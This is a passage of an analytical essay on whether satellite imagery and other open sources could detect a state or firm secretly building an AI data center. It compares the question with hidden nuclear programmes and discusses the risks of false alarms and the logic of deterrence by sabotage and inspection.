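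Nobody knows these quantities for the leader's project in the running case, but satellite records show how long data centers take to build.

### From bare earth to a working data center

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of that time is spent on planning, when there is nothing to photograph. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a capacity of 1 gigawatt, which is almost seven times what the leader needs.

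A site of the leader's size can be ready much sooner. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an industry estimate that xAI's Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for other large sites. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus in 122 days after being told it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It saved time by using an existing factory building, which would also suit a leader trying to hide its site.

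Data center construction is getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that the median build time for 138 American projects, which the company monitored weekly by satellite, was five months shorter than older planning assumptions. In 2025 Meta installed chips in large tents while the permanent building was still under construction.

Satellites take pictures often enough to follow a project that lasts months. According to Epoch AI, free low-resolution images are available about every three days, though clouds spoil some of them and high-resolution images are sporadic. A six-month project would appear in about 60 free images, or 20 if clouds ruined two thirds. Commercial satellites can return to a target daily or even several times a day, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *What Satellite Imagery Can Tell Us About China’s Military Build Up*, but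 somebody has to know where to aim them.

A bigger cause of delay is that the parts that distinguish a data center from a warehouse are added late in construction. In the Federation of American Scientists' list of construction stages, the cooling equipment and substations come after the foundations, steel frame, roof and outer walls. Epoch AI assumes that about 150 days pass between a finished roof and the start of operation. Analysts may therefore notice a building site a year before it opens but be unable to tell that it is a data center until the last few months.

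The next table gives three invented cases. In the last one, AI and robots cut construction time to three months. The six months allowed for a response is roughly how long it took to act on strong evidence about secret nuclear sites in Iran and Syria.

| | Ordinary construction | Fast construction | Robot builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 15 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| From opening to decisive advantage | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
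| Analysts identify the site | Month 11 | Month 4 | Month 2 |
| Checking, persuading and responding | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Usable warning | 10 months | 2 months | None; the response is 2 months late |

Better AI could help analysts identify the site earlier, but it would do less to speed up ministers, allies and inspectors. If robots did the building, identifying the site on the first day would still leave the analysts' government no time to spare.

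The time from opening to decisive advantage is the most uncertain number in the table. A leader that starts with 10,000 robots and needs a million would wait more than six and a half years if the number doubled every year, and about 20 months if it doubled every three months. A leader that uses a data center to design a cyberweapon might need only weeks. Outsiders are therefore likely to have much more time to respond to the robot factory than to the data center, although the factory is harder to identify.

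### How outsiders learned of secret nuclear programmes

Several states have hidden large nuclear projects from rivals that had every reason to look for them.

| Project | Work began | When outsiders knew | What revealed it | Role of open sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors, after Iraq lost a war | Very little |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | August 2002 in public, probably earlier in secret | An exile opposition group | Commercial images helped show its purpose |
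| Syria's reactor near the Euphrates | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside, which Israeli intelligence obtained | None until after Israel bombed it that September |
| North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon | About 1980 | Early 1980s | American spy satellites; inspectors found false plutonium accounts in 1992 | Very little |
| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | About 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists | Almost none |

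Iraq concealed the most. Allison and Herzog write that international safeguards largely missed its nuclear programme. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the 1991 war began, but inspectors later found more than 20. The programme's purpose had also been unclear. In a study described by the Wilson Center, the CIA saw "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on acquiring a weapons capability, but thought that seeking one would fit Iraq's regional ambitions.

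A human source provided the location of Iran's Natanz site, which an exile group described as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Four months later, a Washington research group used commercial satellite images to argue that it was probably for enriching uranium, and inspectors visited in February 2003. American, British and French leaders, not open sources, revealed Iran's other hidden enrichment plant, Fordow, in 2009 (The National Interest, *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*), after their intelligence agencies had watched it in secret.

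American analysts had noticed the Syrian building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. Syria had put false walls and a roof around the reactor to hide its resemblance to the one at Yongbyon. North Korea put its enrichment plant in an existing building at one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, and outsiders learned what was inside when their North Korean hosts let them in.

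Open-source analysts have had clearer success finding Chinese missile silos. In 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a missile training area where China was building new silos under inflatable domes. In the summer of 2021, other researchers used the domes to find three more fields, with room for 320 silos, within a month, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The domes were partly meant to hide the silos from satellites, but they all looked alike and little else in the desert looked like them. A leader in AI that disguised many sites in the same way could also make them easier to find.

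The nuclear record probably makes detection look easier than it is, because it leaves out any programme that nobody has found. But most of these projects began when there were few commercial satellites and no AI to search their images, so we can't conclude that open sources will miss the next one as often. Still, most of the successful detections needed something that today's software cannot supply, such as a defector or a photograph from inside.

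Intelligence agencies have far better access than open-source analysts, but they too have mostly erred by underestimating. Research described at Good Authority found that, since the 1960s, underestimates of countries' nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. Large errors may be rare, but assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and for those that also produced nuclear energy. A leader in AI with a large civilian industry would resemble the nuclear programmes that analysts assessed least accurately.

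### The false alarm of 2003

The main exception is Iraq in 2003. The American government justified an invasion by saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Search teams later found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

The two errors about Iraq are connected. Because analysts had missed so much before 1991, they tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things again. Under that assumption, finding nothing can never reduce suspicion.

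An official commission later found that the analysts had also seen signs of growing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites without realizing that satellites were photographing those sites more often. The number of pictures with lorries in them could rise even if the number of lorries had not changed. A program that watches thousands of suspicious buildings could easily repeat this error. It should count lorries per picture, not per month, and compare each site with ordinary ones photographed equally often.

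### Building in plain sight

An owner can admit that a building exists and still lie about what it is for. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A large AI data center is as conspicuous as a silo but has even more uses than a fermenter. The robot factory has the same problem because similar robots could stack shelves or carry ammunition.

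An open data center industry as large as China's could provide a lot of cover for one more site. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 data centers in China, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. The leader's 150 MW would be about 0.6% of that. Published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so nobody could find one extra site by checking the total.

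Even close study of a site can leave outsiders unsure what it is used for. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of computing power for AI. Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models. But the campus probably serves many kinds of users, and neither the images nor the documents show what each user does with it.

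A leader that owns such a site openly could switch it in a day from answering customers' questions to designing weapons. Allison and Herzog describe a nuclear version of this strategy, called hedging, in which a state develops the technical ability to make a bomb under a legal civilian programme but puts off deciding whether to make one. Its rivals may know exactly what it has built and still get no warning of the decision.

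Visits don't always settle the question either. The United States discovered Israel's nuclear project at Dimona in late 1960. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, the project included a six-story underground plant for separating plutonium that very few people knew about, even among the French and Israelis who had agreed to build it. American scientists visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding the plant.

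### The Beijing Military City

The clearest example of the limits of public evidence is a military complex that China is building in southwest Beijing. It covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and there are signs of underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, argues that the complex could hide a data center for developing human-level AI. The army's presence would explain the heavy security, and a nearby lake could supply cooling and hide some of the heat.

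In what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. As he notes, a government with a secret programme would try to conceal the evidence, so finding none is only weak evidence that no such computing exists. Xataka On's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Scale of China's Military Ambitions* mentions other guesses about the site, including a high-level administrative center and a training base. Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) also reports little public evidence that the Chinese state expects human-level AI soon enough to call for extreme measures.

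Public evidence could test the most ambitious version of this idea, a data center of several gigawatts. Such a data center would need huge power lines and give off more heat than a lake could easily absorb. If years of thermal images and grid maps showed neither, one of that size would be very unlikely. But a large underground command post has good reason to include its own substation, generators and cooling. If 100,000 chips sat beside it, their power and cooling equipment might look like part of the command post. Only someone with access to the building, its records or its staff could rule out such a cluster.

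### Evidence that anyone can check

Public evidence is easier to share than secret intelligence. A government that publishes a photograph taken by a spy may expose the spy, and the United States did not release the pictures from inside the Syrian reactor until seven months after the bombing. Publishing a commercial satellite image carries no such risk. If an ally doubts the image, it can order its own from a company in another country, which matters most when the government making the accusation has been wrong before.

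The Iraq case shows that sharing evidence can expose errors quickly. The American claims about Iraq relied partly on documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger. The United States gave these documents to international inspectors in February 2003, and in early March the inspectors publicly reported that they were forged. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Evidence that anyone can check is therefore a protection only if decision-makers wait for it to be checked.

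Because images can be fabricated, the leader can prolong the checking by calling a genuine picture of its factory a fake. The claim only has to give a hesitant ally a reason to ask for another month, even if no specialist believes it. In the example of fast construction above, two such months would use up all the usable warning.

Publishing a warning also alerts the leader that it has been detected. Allison and Herzog expect a state caught hiding a nuclear programme to pause, give it up or rush to build a bomb. An AI leader that rushed ahead in the same way would leave its rivals less time than they thought they had.

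Governments decide how much proof is enough partly on political grounds. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from technical experts. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Opponents of acting against a leader in AI could likewise always ask for more evidence, while supporters could treat any remaining doubt as proof of concealment.

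### Deterrence that depends on detection

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, works only if states can detect a bid for dominance early enough to sabotage it, and if the AI's builder expects them to do so. A builder that thinks it can finish in secret has much less reason to hold back.

Late detection is a bigger problem for software than for factories. A system that discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it, because destroying the data center no longer destroys the model. A robot factory remains a single target at least until its robots have built others.

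Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on a ladder of responses, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They recognize that rumours alone could make states fear that a rival is fortifying its project. What a state does about a rumour depends on which mistake it fears more. If it assumes that an attack would work, it will prefer to attack when:

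Chance that the project is real × harm of doing nothing > chance that it is innocent × harm of a needless attack

If a state thinks that being dominated would be nine times as bad as a needless attack, it would have reason to attack a suspected site once the chance that it is the hidden one exceeds 10%. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit innocent sites. In the earlier car-parts example, three reports that might all have come from one source gave the plant a 33% chance of being the hidden site, which would be more than enough for this state to attack. The more decisive states believe AI to be, the weaker the evidence they would act on.

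Rare errors add up when there are many sites to watch. Suppose rivals watch 100 large, ambiguous sites, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of producing a convincing false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in any year is then 63%. If one false alarm in 20 led to an attack, the chance of a mistaken attack within ten years would be about 39%. Because the alarm was false, the victim would see the attack as unprovoked and might well retaliate, which would start the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

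Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which helps to disguise sabotage. For the same reason, a leader whose run fails by accident may wrongly believe that a rival sabotaged it.

A successful attack can also make the next project harder to find. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's publicly known Osirak reactor. Iraq then began the secret enrichment programme that outsiders largely missed for ten years.

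When evidence is weak, demanding an inspection is better than attacking, because a needless inspection does far less harm than a needless attack. If a needless inspection did only a hundredth of the harm of ignoring a real project, a 1% chance that the project was real would justify asking for one. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to insist on inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day report whether a site is dangerous without revealing its other secrets. Daley is more cautious. States might trade warnings with each other if none of them expects a small lead to last, but a leader that expects its lead to become permanent has little to gain from allowing inspections.
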